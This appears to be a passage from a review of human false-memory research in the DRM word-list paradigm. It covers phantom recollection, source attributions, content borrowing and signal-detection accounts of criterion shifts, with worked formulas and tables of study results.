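In fuzzy-trace theory, recollection comes from verbatim traces, and nobody has a verbatim trace of a word that was not presented. To explain why people still report remembering lures, Charles Brainerd, Valerie Reyna and colleagues proposed that a very strong match with the gist of a list can produce an experience that people mistake for recollection. They called it *phantom recollection*. In the activation/monitoring framework, people make the same judgments because they mistakenly attach real details of the studied words to the lure.

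To estimate how often phantom recollection occurs, Brainerd and colleagues used a method called *conjoint recognition*, which they introduced in 1999 and applied to phantom recollection in 2001. It dispenses with remember and know judgments. Instead, different people, or the same people on different parts of the test, receive one of three instructions:

- accept only words that were on the lists
- accept only new words that are related in meaning to the lists
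- accept words of either kind

The correct response to "sleep" is to reject it under the first instruction and accept it under the other two. As in the model by Parks and colleagues, *R* is the probability that people recollect something that rules out having heard the word, and so recognise it as new but related. If they don't, they have a phantom recollection with probability *P* and believe they heard it. If neither happens, the word's meaning seems familiar with probability *S*. The model assumes that familiarity leads people to accept the word under any of the three instructions, because both old words and new related words fit the gist. If the word's meaning doesn't seem familiar either, they guess, and accept the word with probability *b*.

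Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives the acceptance rates for lures. With *V* for the first instruction, *G* for the second and *E* for the third, they are:

*V* = (1 − *R*) × [*P* + (1 − *P*)*S* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *S*)*b*]

*G* = *R* + (1 − *R*)(1 − *P*) × [*S* + (1 − *S*)*b*]

*E* = *R* + (1 − *R*) × [*P* + (1 − *P*)*S* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *S*)*b*]

*P* is missing from the sum in the second equation because someone who "remembers" hearing "sleep" should refuse to call it new. In practice *b* can differ between the instructions, and researchers estimate it from how often people accept unrelated words under each instruction. If *b* is the same under all the instructions, subtraction gives the two quantities of most interest, *E* − *V* = *R* and *E* − *G* = (1 − *R*)*P*.

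Suppose people accept lures 70% of the time under the first instruction, 50% under the second and 80% under the third. Then *R* = 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10, so people correctly rule out a tenth of the lures. *P* = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − *R*) = 0.30 / 0.90 = 0.33, so a third of the lures that people do not rule out would produce a phantom recollection. If nobody guesses, *S* = 0.67.

The main weakness of the method is that it infers phantom recollection from a refusal to call the lure new. A person could refuse because of phantom recollection, or because the word feels so familiar that it must have been on the recording. The model rules out the second reason by assuming that familiarity is equally good grounds for accepting a word under all three instructions. If strong familiarity makes people think "heard" and moderate familiarity makes them think "related", some of what the model counts as *P* is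 strong familiarity. This is the one-process objection to remember judgments, applied to a different test.

Dehon takes results from this kind of modelling as support for the view that people consciously recollect lures roughly as they recollect studied words. This evidence doesn't depend on what people understand by "remember", but it shows more directly that people treat a lure as a word they heard than that they vividly experience hearing it. Fuzzy-trace theorists can accept part of this objection, because in their theory phantom recollection comes from strong gist.

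### Estimates of recollection for lures

Researchers who accept the two-process account can also estimate recollection from remember judgments. They correct for people who say "remember" too freely by using the judgments of new words:

recollection = (remember rate for the word type − remember rate for new words) / (1 − remember rate for new words)

Familiarity needs a different correction. People can judge a word "know" only if they have not judged it "remember", so the rate of know judgments understates how many words were familiar. Dividing that rate by one minus the remember rate corrects for this, if recollection and familiarity are independent.

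For the 1995 lists without a recall test, the first formula gives a recollection estimate of (0.38 − 0.02) / 0.98 = 0.37 for lures and 0.40 for studied words. The familiarity estimate is 0.34 / 0.62 = 0.55 for lures and 0.24 / 0.59 = 0.41 for studied words. On this account, students recollected the lures almost as often as the words they had heard, and found the lures more familiar.

*Examining the effects of pleasantness ratings on correct and false recognition* (Alvarez-Martinez, Sampedro-Vizcaya and Fernandez-Rey, 2024) found a much larger gap in recollection. In the study, 114 Spanish psychology students saw 16 lists of six words each. One group only read the words, another rated how pleasant each word was, and a third checked whether each word contained the letter "E".

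| Task during the lists | Lures called "old" | Recollection, lures | Recollection, studied words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 46% | .20 | .46 |
| Rating pleasantness | 44% | .25 | .64 |
| Looking for the letter "E" | 41% | .11 | .27 |

In every group, the estimate for lures was less than half the estimate for studied words. The lists were much shorter than those from 1995, the students read the words instead of hearing them, and there was no recall test beforehand, any of which could have reduced false recollection. The near match between lures and studied words in 1995 therefore seems to result from conditions that particularly favoured false recollection, especially when students had recalled the lists first. Estimates also vary with the method. Parks and colleagues, who used only confidence ratings, estimated false recollection at practically zero in one DRM study.

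The three groups accepted lures at similar rates, but those who had rated pleasantness falsely recollected them more often than those who had looked for the letter "E" (.25 against .11, p = .002). Thinking about the list words' meaning helped students recollect those words, but apparently also gave them more false recollections. Both theories can explain this, since thinking about meaning could either strengthen the gist enough to produce phantom recollection or give people more details to attach to the wrong word.

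Alvarez-Martinez and colleagues then tested another 136 students on 12 lists and asked one group to think of a single reason why each word was pleasant or unpleasant. This group accepted 48% of the lures, compared with 61% for students who only read the words. Their recollection estimate for studied words was also higher, at .75 against .51. The estimates of recollection for lures did not differ significantly between the groups, so although the task helped students reject some lures, there was no clear sign that it stopped them from "remembering" others.

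## Detail attached to words that were never heard

A remember judgment shows that someone believes they recollect something about hearing "sleep", but not what they recollect. One person may have a vague memory that it came near "bed", while another seems to hear the man saying it. Some researchers therefore also ask for a *source attribution*, a judgment of where a remembered word came from, such as which of two speakers said it. Others ask people to rate how well they remember details such as the word's sound and its place in the list.

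No answer about who said "sleep" can be right, because nobody said it. But if a woman read the whole sleep list and a man read the other lists, researchers can check whether people attribute "sleep" to the woman, as they probably would if it had been on her list.

### Which voice said it

Payne and colleagues had two people speak the list words, and found that subjects were willing to say which speaker had said the lures they recalled. This may not mean much, since a cooperative subject who has to choose between two speakers may simply pick one.

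In *Source attributions and false memories*, Lampinen, Neuschatz and Payne (1999) tested whether people name a speaker only to oblige the experimenter, in which case they should have little confidence in their answers and change them readily. People named a speaker more often for lures than for unrelated words, and they were more confident in those answers and less likely to change them. They were most confident about the studied words, and changed those answers least. Dehon adds that after a strong warning about such errors, people changed more of their answers for lures than for studied words, but still attributed many lures to a speaker.

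Politeness therefore can't be the whole explanation, but people could still be inferring who said the word rather than remembering it. Someone who is sure that "sleep" was on a list, and remembers that a woman read that list, can confidently conclude that she said "sleep" without any memory of how it sounded.

That reasoning doesn't work if two speakers share each list. Roediger, McDermott and colleagues (2004), in *Illusory recollection of voices*, ran four experiments, using either one voice for each list or a mixture of two. They also varied whether people saw or heard the words on the recognition test:

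| Voices in each list | Test words | Voice people often named for lures | Voice people often named for studied words |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Seen | The list's voice | The correct voice |
| Two | Seen | One of the two voices | The correct voice |
| One | Heard | The list's voice | The list's voice |
| Two | Heard | The voice speaking the test word | The voice speaking the test word |

In the experiment with one voice per list and a visual test, people could decline to name a voice, but they often named the list's voice for a lure anyway. They still named voices for lures when two voices read each list, so they can't have been relying only on who had read the list.

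Most surprisingly, when the test words for mixed lists were spoken, people tended to name whichever voice was speaking, even if they had originally heard the word in the other voice. They had been fairly accurate about mixed lists when they saw the test words, so hearing a voice at the test seems to have overridden what they could otherwise remember. A person can therefore remember a word they really heard and still name the wrong voice.

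Even without a voice at the test, the words each speaker read seem to influence which speaker people credit with the lure. In one condition of *Backward associative strength determines source attributions given to false memories* (Hicks and Hancock, 2002), a man and a woman each read half of a list, and one half evoked the lure more strongly. People who falsely recognised or recalled the lure more often attributed it to the speaker of the stronger half. For example, if the woman had read the words most likely to make people think of "sleep", they tended to say that she had also said "sleep".

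According to Dehon, people also attribute lures more often to the less distinctive of two sources. They may reason that they would remember more about the word if it had come from the more distinctive source, which would again make the attribution partly an inference.

Tringali and Huff (2025), in *Critical lure source details are "correctly" attributed to both directly related and mediated lists*, measured how often people match a lure to its list, using colours instead of voices. They showed 91 students 12 lists, each entirely in red or entirely in blue. Six were ordinary DRM lists. The others were *mediated lists*, whose words lead to the lure only through a word that is not on the list. "Faucet", for example, suggests "water", which suggests "river". On the test, the words appeared in black, and students classified each as red, blue or new:

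| Type of word | Called "old" | Given the list's colour | Given the other colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studied words, DRM lists | 77% | 48% | 29% |
| Critical lures, DRM lists | 75% | 48% | 27% |
| Studied words, mediated lists | 72% | 41% | 31% |
| Critical lures, mediated lists | 53% | 30% | 23% |

For DRM lists, students matched lures to the list's colour about as consistently as they matched studied words. If people who don't know the colour guess red and blue equally often, the gap between answers naming the list's colour and answers naming the other colour shows how often they weren't just guessing. That gap is 19 of the 77 percentage points for studied words (about 25%) and 21 of the 75 for lures (28%).

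Unlike the students in the first voice experiment, these students had to choose a colour for every word they called old. Each list had a single colour, so they could answer "red" for "sleep" just by remembering that the sleep list was red. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that people attach a list's details to its lure, but does not show that they picture the lure in red.

### How much detail people report

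With ratings, people can say that they remember a detail only faintly or not at all. Marcia Johnson and colleagues developed the Memory Characteristics Questionnaire in 1988 to compare memories of real and imagined events. It has 38 questions about qualities such as vividness, visual detail and setting. DRM researchers use shorter versions.

Norman and Schacter used six such questions in their second experiment, which also produced the confidence ratings described earlier. Whenever people called a word old, they rated from 1 (no memory) to 7 (a vivid memory) whether they remembered:

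- what the word had sounded like
- where it had come in the list
- the words immediately before or after it
- reacting to it when they heard it
- associating it with other words they had heard
- having a specific thought about it

The questions came in random order, and the experimenters encouraged people to take their time. The main analysis covers only words that people were sure were old, so it compares true and false memories held with the same stated confidence. It leaves out one student who accepted no lures.

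| Detail | Students, studied words | Students, lures | Older adults, studied words | Older adults, lures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4.25 | 3.35 | 4.58 | 4.14 |
| List position | 5.02 | 4.14 | 4.80 | 4.46 |
| Neighbouring words | 4.45 | 4.11 | 3.61 | 3.58 |
| Reaction | 5.18 | 4.61 | 4.94 | 4.59 |
| Association | 6.47 | 6.22 | 6.21 | 6.12 |
| Thought | 5.32 | 4.72 | 5.19 | 4.79 |

The students reported less memory of how the lures had sounded, where they had come in the list, how they had reacted to them and what they had thought than they did for the words they had heard, and all four differences were statistically significant. Their ratings for association were very high for both kinds of word and did not differ significantly. This makes sense, since "sleep" is associated with the rest of its list. A memory of those associations is often accurate, but it is weak evidence that anyone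 spoke the word.

Ratings of memory for neighbouring words did not separate lures from studied words. This is harder to explain, because a lure was not on the list and so had no neighbours. Norman and Schacter suspect that people instead rated whether they remembered any other words from the same list. If so, people can give "sleep" a high rating because they remember "bed" and "tired", just as they can use those words to justify a remember judgment.

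The differences were smaller in the older adults, significantly so for list position and almost significantly for sound, mainly because they rated the lures higher than the students did. Combined with their readiness to call lures old, this suggests that older adults have less distinctive information to rule out a lure. Norman and Schacter also raise the possibility that older adults make less use of the information they have.

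Mather, Henkel and Johnson (1997), in *Evaluating characteristics of false memories*, likewise found that people reported less auditory detail and fewer remembered feelings and reactions for lures than for studied words. According to Dehon, they also found higher association ratings for lures, whereas Norman and Schacter found no reliable difference. In both studies, people reported less detail about sound and reactions for lures, as one would expect if nobody had said the word.

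Although the detail reported for lures was weaker, the students still gave them an average rating of 3.35 for sound, when an accurate rating would have been 1. Ratings also depend on how strongly a list suggests its lure. Dehon cites a 2003 experiment by Gallo and Roediger in which people reported more detail for lures after studying more of their associates.

### Why an average can't identify a false memory

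Asking how well someone remembers a detail, such as the sound of a word, and believing only high ratings would not work well as a test for false memories. The group averages differ reliably, but ratings vary too much between people.

Norman and Schacter's standard errors imply that the students' average sound ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 for studied words and 1.6 for lures, while the difference between the two averages was only 0.9. Suppose someone sees one rating from an unknown student and must decide whether the word was studied or a lure, with both equally likely. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, the best cut-off would give the right answer about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The real accuracy would probably be lower, because single ratings vary more than a student's average.

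Knowing how a particular person uses the scale would help to tell lures from studied words, but not reliably. By a similar calculation, about one student in five would give lures a higher average sound rating than studied words. Asking about several details could also help, although someone who reports a vivid sound may well report a vivid reaction too.

Dehon makes the same point about the research as a whole. Differences between true and false memories tend to be subtle and appear in averages, while a particular false memory can closely resemble a true one. This matters for courts, which judge witnesses partly by how vividly they describe their memories.

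Brain scans have not provided a clear way to tell true recognition from false. Norman and Schacter describe a 1996 study in which regions that process speech sounds were more active when people recognised words they had heard than when they accepted lures. But Dehon's 2012 review found broadly similar activity for true and false recognition, with differences that varied from study to study. Two of the studies separated remember judgments from know judgments and found no important difference in activity between remembering a lure and remembering a studied word.

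### Questioning people more closely

If memories of lures have less sensory detail on average, people might reject more lures when they have to look for that detail. Mather and colleagues found some support for this. They either kept the words from each list together or mixed words from several lists, and asked people for either remember/know judgments or detailed ratings. When people had studied mixed lists and gave detailed ratings, they accepted significantly fewer lures than studied words.

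Both changes could help, because mixing the lists makes each list's theme less obvious, and detailed questions make people notice that they can't remember a word's sound. The result does not show that detailed questions would work equally well after people have heard fifteen words about sleep in a row.

Norman and Schacter's two experiments give a rough idea of what happens in that case, because both used the same lists and presented each list's words together. Students accepted 65% of the lures in the first experiment, or 77% if they had to explain their answers. In the second, different students rated specific details and accepted 52%. Acceptance of studied words fell much less. Older adults also accepted fewer lures in the second experiment.

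This comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments also used different response scales. People in the second experiment accepted fewer lures even from lists they had not heard, so they may have been more cautious. Still, specific questions went with fewer false memories, while requests for an explanation did not. Someone who has to explain why they remember "needle" can mention "thread", but that does not answer a question about how "needle" sounded.

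Dehon describes a more direct test of this idea, in which Geraci and McCabe removed the mention of other list words from the remember instructions. People then gave fewer remember judgments to lures, but no fewer to studied words. Some of the original remember judgments for lures must therefore have depended on what people remembered about other words.

People may also reject lures when they can't remember details they would expect to remember. *The modality effect in false recognition* suggests that monitoring at the test helps explain why false memories differ between lists that people see and lists they hear. For instance, someone who has seen a list might reject "sleep" because they can't remember what it looked like on the screen.

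### Thinking of the lure during the list

One possible explanation for the details people report about a lure such as "sleep" is that they thought of the word while listening and later mistook the thought for a memory of hearing it. They may correctly remember when the thought occurred and how they felt about it, but believe these are details of hearing the word.

People sometimes say they thought of the lure during the list, and according to Dehon some give this as their reason for recognising it. Further evidence comes from *How do associative and phonemic overlap interact to boost illusory recollection?* (Hutchison, Meade and colleagues, 2017), in which 84 students heard 30 lists of 17 words. Each list had eight associates of a lure, eight associates of a different word, and one extra word in the middle. When the lure was "sleep", the extra word was "slam" (similar beginning), "beep" (similar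 ending) or "yawn" (related meaning).

After each list, the students wrote down the words they could recall and made remember/know judgments. When the extra word came after the associates of "sleep", the students falsely recalled and "remembered" lures on 14% of lists with a word like "slam" and 7% of lists with a word like "yawn". When the extra word came before the associates, the figures were 7% and 8%.

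This dependence on order is the important result because it counts against the idea that "slam" makes it harder, during recall, to tell the sound of "sleep" from the sounds of words on the list. That difficulty should have been the same wherever the associates came. Hutchison and colleagues instead draw on a theory of speech recognition in which the first sounds of a word bring several candidates to mind, and the context favours one of them. After eight words about sleep, the opening of "slam" may briefly make a listener think of "sleep".

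When the associates came first, the results for words like "beep" fell between the other two and did not differ significantly from either, so they are less helpful. The students also did not report what they were thinking during the lists, so the experiment supports the explanation only indirectly.

Some of the detail people report may come from having consciously thought of the lure, but probably not most of it. The main evidence against a larger role is that people who consciously think of a lure do not seem more likely to "remember" it later. Dehon cites several studies that looked for this relationship and did not find it.

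People may also link details to a lure without consciously thinking of it. Hicks and Hancock explain their results this way, proposing that a word that strongly activates "sleep" also links it to the voice speaking at that moment, so the link forms during the list rather than through a biased choice at the test. Alternatively, "sleep" could bring its strongest associates to mind at the test, along with the voice that spoke them.

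Tringali and Huff used mediated lists partly to test whether activation can link a colour to a lure without an obvious theme. Students assigned lures from these lists to the list's colour slightly more often than to the other colour (30% against 23%, p = .04). But averaged across students, they chose the list's colour for only 52.5% of the mediated lures they accepted, barely more than the 50% expected from guessing. They also called 44% of control words old, compared with 53% of these lures. The evidence that activation alone can link a colour to a lure is therefore weak, and Tringali and Huff acknowledge that they cannot rule out that similarity of meaning contributed.

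Neither conscious thought nor automatic activation during the list explains why people in the 2004 experiment named the voice speaking at the test, because that voice could have become attached to the lure during the list only by coincidence.

### Borrowing a detail from a studied word

*Content borrowing* means attaching a true detail of a studied word to a word that was not studied. For example, a listener may remember the voice that spoke a studied word, or a thought they had about it, but later attach that memory to the lure "sleep". Norman and Schacter thought this might explain why people reported so much sensory detail for lures.

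Researchers usually find it hard to show where a detail came from, because they don't know what people were thinking as they studied the words. In *Compelling untruths*, Lampinen, Meier and colleagues (2005) asked people to think aloud while they studied the lists and while they took the test. The researchers could then compare the reasons people gave for a remember judgment with what those people had said while studying.

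In an example Dehon quotes, one person saw "sugar" in the list and remarked that it was fattening but good. When "sweet" appeared on the test, the same person said, "I remember liking sweets but thinking that they are gonna make me fat." The person had thought much the same thing earlier, but about "sugar". Many of the reasons people gave for "remembering" lures matched earlier remarks about studied words in this way.

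Lampinen and colleagues propose that when "sweet" seems familiar, people search their memory for something that would explain why. They find a detail that fits and accept it as confirmation that they heard the word, without noticing that the detail belongs to "sugar". The search would usually work well for a word that had been on the list, because most of the details people found would belong to that word.

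This account predicts more borrowing when the lure is very familiar or when people have only a loose memory of which detail belongs to which word. Much of the evidence that Dehon reviews fits:

- People borrowed more details for critical lures than for weakly related words.
- They borrowed more after lists of 15 words than after lists of 5 or 10.
- They borrowed more after two days or two weeks than on an immediate test.
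- Borrowing was frequent in older adults, who often have trouble remembering which details go together.

The two-week result comes from a 2008 study by Lampinen and other colleagues, who again had people think aloud. Fuzzy-trace theory offers a reason why people might not report less detail as they forget the lists. Verbatim traces may break up over time and leave loose details that people can attach to the gist. However, an earlier experiment found fewer remember judgments after 48 hours, for both lures and studied words. After a delay, people may retain fewer details but more easily attach them to the wrong words.

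Distraction during the lists has also increased false remembering, which fits both explanations equally well. It fits content borrowing because distracted people form weaker links between words and details. It fits the idea that people thought of the lure because distracted people may be worse at keeping track of what they heard and what they only thought. Both explanations can apply to the same memory, since the person who called sugar fattening may also have been thinking about sweet things in general.

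Borrowing also helps explain why rich detail can both prevent false memories and appear in those that still occur. In *Encoding context and false recognition memories*, researchers gave the list words distinctive visual or verbal contexts. People accepted fewer lures, and gave fewer remember judgments to those they accepted. But when they accepted a lure from a list with added context, they tended to say it had also appeared with such a context.

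Some results are harder to reconcile with this account. Dehon reports less false remembering for lists of words that sound alike, such as "kit", "fat" and "hat" for "cat", and for lists of members of a category. If familiarity starts the search, any lure that seems familiar enough should attract borrowed details, whatever the type of list. Some people also justify lures with details that match nothing they said during the list. They may have thought of those details without saying them aloud, or they may have made them up at the test.

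### Mistaking ease for memory

On Jacoby and colleagues' view, described earlier, people may take the ease with which "sleep" comes to mind as a sign that they heard it. They may then imagine how it sounded and mistake the imagined sound for a memory. Unlike a borrowed detail, an imagined one need not have come from a word on the list.

The 2004 results from mixed lists and a spoken test fit this account well. When people hear a voice say "sleep" during the test, they can easily imagine the same voice saying it earlier, which may be why they tended to name that voice. Dehon describes a 2007 experiment by Dodson in which people's claimed memories also included a misleading voice heard at the test.

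Dehon reports unpublished work in which she and Willems changed how easily people could process printed test words, for instance by altering their contrast with the background. This affected remember judgments for critical lures, even when people had not studied the corresponding lists. The effect on unstudied lists is useful evidence because people had no list to borrow details from and no reason to have thought of the lure earlier. But Dehon also cites a 2008 study by Karpicke, McCabe and Roediger as evidence against the idea that ease of processing explains false remembering, so its effect remains uncertain.

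Ease alone also can't explain which details people report. Finding a word printed in black easy to read doesn't suggest that it appeared in red earlier, or that a woman rather than a man said it. When people match a lure to its list's colour, or to the speaker of its strongest associates, they must be using some information from the list. The think-aloud studies support this, since details that people seemed to invent at the test were less common than borrowed details or earlier thoughts about the lure itself.

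## A false memory or a lenient decision

People could call "sleep" old without misremembering anything. Someone who notices that a list is about sleep might reason that "sleep" was probably on it, and accept it on weaker evidence than they would want for an unrelated word like "church". Miller and Wolford (1999), in *The Role of Criterion Shift in False Memory*, argued that this explains most of the illusion. To test the idea, researchers can use signal detection theory to separate how much evidence people have from how much they require.

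### Evidence and criterion

Signal detection theory assumes that every test word gives a person some amount of evidence, called its *strength of evidence*, that it was on a list. This evidence may come from familiarity, remembered details or both. The strengths of studied words form a bell-shaped (normal) distribution, and those of new words form another with a lower average. The distributions overlap, so some new words seem stronger than some studied ones. People therefore have to choose a *criterion* and say "old" to any word whose strength exceeds it.

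If strengths have a standard deviation of 1, the share of any type of word that people call old is:

P("old") = Φ(average strength − criterion)

As before, Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given value. Researchers can't observe strengths or criteria directly, but they can calculate two measures from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. *Sensitivity* (*d*′) is the distance between the averages for studied and new words. *Bias* (*c*) is the position of the criterion relative to the point halfway between those averages. A negative bias means that people lean towards "old", and a positive one that they lean towards "new". With *z* as the inverse of Φ:

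*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

Miller and Wolford show why this matters with two imaginary groups who study the same unrelated words. One group says "old" only when quite sure, and accepts 52% of the studied words and 5% of the new ones. The other says "old" if there is any chance at all, and accepts 90% of the studied words and 50% of the new ones. Bias is 0.80 in the strict group and −0.64 in the lenient one. The lenient group accepts new words about as often as the strict group accepts studied words, but few researchers would conclude that the lenient group has false memories of half the new words.

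### Putting the lure on the list

The 1995 experiments could not provide these measures for critical lures, because the students never heard the critical words and so had no hit rate for them. Miller and Wolford repeated the second 1995 experiment with 24 Dartmouth students but this time included the critical words in some lists. Each student heard 12 of the original lists. Four left out the critical word as usual, and in the other eight it replaced the first or tenth word. The test used the replaced words, such as "bed", as related words that the student had not heard. Each student also heard two lists of unrelated words.

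The students made remember/know judgments. In a second experiment, 19 other students rated their confidence on a six-point scale instead.

| Type of word | "Old", first experiment | "Remember", first experiment | "Old", second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical word, heard | 97% | 80% | 96% |
| Critical lure, not heard | 81% | 44% | 78% |
| Related word, heard | 88% | 72% | 86% |
| Related word, not heard | 36% | 14% | 42% |
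| Unrelated word, heard | 60% | 44% | 67% |
| Unrelated word, not heard | 11% | 3% | 22% |

As in 1995, students accepted lures about as often as related words they had heard (81% against 88%, not a significant difference). But they accepted the critical words significantly more often when they had heard them, and 82% of those "old" responses were remember judgments, compared with 54% for lures. The difference was even larger in free recall. Students wrote down 27% of the lures in the first experiment and 42% in the second, compared with 83% to 96% of the critical words they had heard, depending on the experiment and the word's position in the list.

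Miller and Wolford then calculated sensitivity and bias, using versions of the measures that allow studied and new words to vary by different amounts:

| Type of word | Sensitivity, first experiment | Bias, first experiment | Sensitivity, second experiment | Bias, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 1.37 | −1.19 | 1.08 | −1.19 |
| Related | 1.63 | −0.35 | 1.46 | −0.41 |
| Unrelated | 1.34 | 0.42 | 1.12 | 0.06 |

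Sensitivity was similar for all three types of word, so hearing a critical word helped students recognise it about as much as hearing any other word did. But bias was very different. Miller and Wolford concluded that students had worked out the lists' themes and required less evidence for words that fitted them, and the least for the critical words, which fitted best. The students' casual remarks showed they had noticed that most words in the lists were closely related.

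On this view, people could also lower their criteria for a remember judgment or a high confidence rating when a word fits a theme, so neither response shows that they have a false memory.

### Strength from presentation and from association

Wixted and Stretch (2000), in *The Case Against a Criterion-Shift Account of False Memory*, replied that the same results follow if people never move the criterion. They put Roediger and McDermott's view into a simple equation, in which a word's strength is the sum of what it gains from being on the list (*P*) and what it gains from its associations with the other words (*A*):

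*S* = *P* + *A*

In their illustration, presentation adds 1 unit of strength on average. Association adds 2 units for a critical word, 1 for a related word and none for an unrelated word. "Needle" therefore has a strength of 0 + 2 = 2 if people haven't heard it, and a related word they have heard, such as "thread", has a strength of 1 + 1 = 2. All the distributions have a standard deviation of 1, and people say "old" to any word with a strength above 1.5.

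Suppose people also say that they are sure of any word above 2.5. The model then predicts:

| Type of word | Average strength | Called "old" | "Sure old" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical word, heard | 3 | 93% | 69% |
| Critical lure, not heard | 2 | 69% | 31% |
| Related word, heard | 2 | 69% | 31% |
| Related word, not heard | 1 | 31% | 7% |
| Unrelated word, heard | 1 | 31% | 7% |
| Unrelated word, not heard | 0 | 7% | 1% |

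In this model, lures and the related words that people heard have identical distributions, so equal shares of them exceed any threshold. Asking people to be surer before they answer would therefore remove the same share of true memories of list words as of false memories of lures. No one could tell from a person's confidence in "needle" and "thread" which one they had heard.

Yet "needle" would be a full unit stronger if it had been on the list. A lure can be as strong as the studied words but weaker than it would be if people had heard it. Roediger and McDermott had claimed only that students could not distinguish lures from the words on the list. Miller and Wolford showed convincingly that a lure doesn't behave as if it had been on the list, but according to Wixted and Stretch, nobody had said that it did.

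Real confidence ratings fit the simplest version of the model less well. In the first 1995 experiment, students accepted lures and studied words almost equally often but were sure of only 58% of the lures, compared with 75% of the studied words. Wixted and Stretch note that the strengths of studied words usually vary more than those of new words, which would put more of the studied words above a high threshold. But to produce the 1995 ratings, the standard deviation would have to be nearly twice as large for studied words as for lures. In the recognition experiments Miller and Wolford cite, it is only about 1.3 times as large for studied words as for new words. The studied words in 1995 may have had something extra, such as recollection of how they sounded, that a single strength value doesn't capture.

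### Why measured bias can't settle it

Bias describes where the criterion lies relative to a pair of distributions. It becomes more negative if people lower the criterion, but also if both distributions move up while the criterion stays still. Wixted and Stretch show that the two accounts can produce exactly the same values:

| Type of word | Strength account: averages if not heard and heard | Strength account: criterion | Criterion account: averages if not heard and heard | Criterion account: criterion | Bias in both |
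|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 2 and 3 | 1.5 | 0 and 1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Related | 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unrelated | 0 and 1 | 1.5 | 0 and 1 | 1.5 | +1 |

For lures, the strength account gives Φ(2 − 1.5) and the criterion account gives Φ(0 − (−0.5)), both of which equal 69%. The two accounts also give the same hit rates, and both give a sensitivity of 1 for every type of word. Responses on an old/new test depend only on the difference between strength and criterion, so we can't tell from hit and false-alarm rates which of the two has changed.

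A reviewer had suggested the alternative to Miller and Wolford, but they thought it less likely. One of their reasons was that equal sensitivity for all three types would be a coincidence if the distributions had moved. But presentation adds the same amount of strength to every word in both models, so equal sensitivity would not be a coincidence.

Miller and Wolford also found that students falsely recalled 68% of lures before they had heard any list containing its critical word, and 32% afterwards. They thought that hearing such a word showed students how strong a genuine memory of one could be, so the students became stricter. Wixted and Stretch question whether the drop is real, since Miller and Wolford reported no statistical test of it. They also point out that the criterion account predicts a rise. If people accept "needle" because they expect lists to contain the word that best fits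 the theme, hearing such a word on a list should strengthen that expectation and lead them to accept more lures.

In Miller and Wolford's second experiment, students who had not heard the corresponding lists accepted 27% of new critical words and 19% of other new words. Critical words seem to have a little more strength even without the lists, but the difference is far too small to explain false-alarm rates of about 80%.

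### Do people change the criterion from word to word?

A recognition test mixes critical, related and unrelated words at random. Wixted and Stretch calculated that Miller and Wolford's students would have had to change criterion more than 40 times in a 72-word test. They doubted that people would do this, because participants in experiments they had published in 1998 did not change criterion even when it was easy and obviously useful.

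In those experiments, people saw red words five times each and blue words once. Everyone noticed that they had learned the red words better. On the test, a new word printed in red should have been easy to reject, since a red word from the list would have seemed very familiar. People who applied a stricter criterion to red words would have made fewer false alarms to them. But the false-alarm rates were 20% for red and 18% for blue in one experiment, and 13% and 15% in the other. When people instead studied a whole list either three times or once, they made fewer false alarms after the better-learned list. People seem willing to adjust their criterion for a whole test but not for each word.

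This is good evidence that people do not make frequent, deliberate adjustments to their criterion, although colour and theme may work differently. People notice a word's relation to a theme as soon as they read the word, but to use its colour they have to think about how often red words appeared. Wixted and Stretch accept that their experiments do not rule out the criterion account.

In *The Strategic Nature of False Recognition in the DRM Paradigm*, Miller, Guerin and Wolford (2011) later simplified that account to two criteria, a lenient one for words that seem related to a theme and a strict one for words that don't. This version is less demanding for people, but it makes the gap between critical lures and other related words harder to explain. Students in the first 1999 experiment accepted 81% of the lures and 36% of the related words they had not heard. If the same criterion applied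 to both, the lures must have been stronger. Otherwise, students often failed to notice that the other words were related.

Studying a list several times reduces false recognition, possibly because people become stricter about words that fit a theme they have learned well. In *Repetition effects in associative false recognition*, Starns, Hicks and Marsh compared this explanation with the possibility that people notice while studying that the critical word is missing. After three experiments, they describe such theme-based criterion shifts as the exception.

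### Warnings and quick answers

If people accept lures because they are lenient about which words they call old, telling them to avoid lures should make them stricter. The timing of the warning matters because people warned before the lists can listen for the missing word, whereas a later warning can affect only what they do at the test.

Roediger and McDermott (1999), in *False alarms about false memories*, reply to Miller and Wolford that false recognition remains high even when people are fully informed about the illusion and told to use a very strict criterion. Gallo, Roediger and McDermott (2001), in *Associative false recognition occurs without strategic criterion shifts*, compared unwarned people with three groups told to avoid accepting critical words, and concluded that the illusion does not depend on a strategic change of criterion. *Strategic Processes In False Recognition Memory*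 controlled how quickly people answered, and found that a warning made them more cautious about all words without reducing the illusion. The illusion was strongest when people had to answer soonest, which counts against deliberate inference as the main cause, because reasoning that a word probably belonged on a list should take time.

Miller and colleagues thought the usual warnings failed because people can't tell which words are critical lures. They instead warned people to avoid accepting words that seemed related to a list, and false alarms to the lures fell from 77% to 46%.

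Cooper, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating a bias account of emotional false memories using a criterion warning*, repeated this online with 162 people. Half of the lists had neutral lures, such as "chair" and "door", and half had negative ones, such as "anger" and "thief". People saw the warning after they had studied all the lists:

| Type of word | No warning | Usual warning about lures | Warning about related words |
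|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral lures | 61% | 54% | 41% |
| Negative lures | 74% | 67% | 53% |
| Studied words, neutral lists | 62% | 59% | 56% |
| Studied words, negative lists | 64% | 63% | 55% |

The usual warning made no significant difference, but the warning about related words reduced false alarms by about 20 percentage points. This shows that people can reject many lures if they try, but not that they originally accepted them by lowering a criterion, since raising a criterion also makes people reject words that really are strong in memory.

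The warning also affected lures more than the two-criterion account would suggest. If people had raised a single criterion for all words related to a theme, by enough to produce the fall in false alarms to lures, then by the formula above they would have accepted only about 42% of the studied words on both kinds of list, but they accepted 56% and 55%. The warning probably prompted some people to check whether they remembered the word itself, and that check would have succeeded more often for words they had seen.

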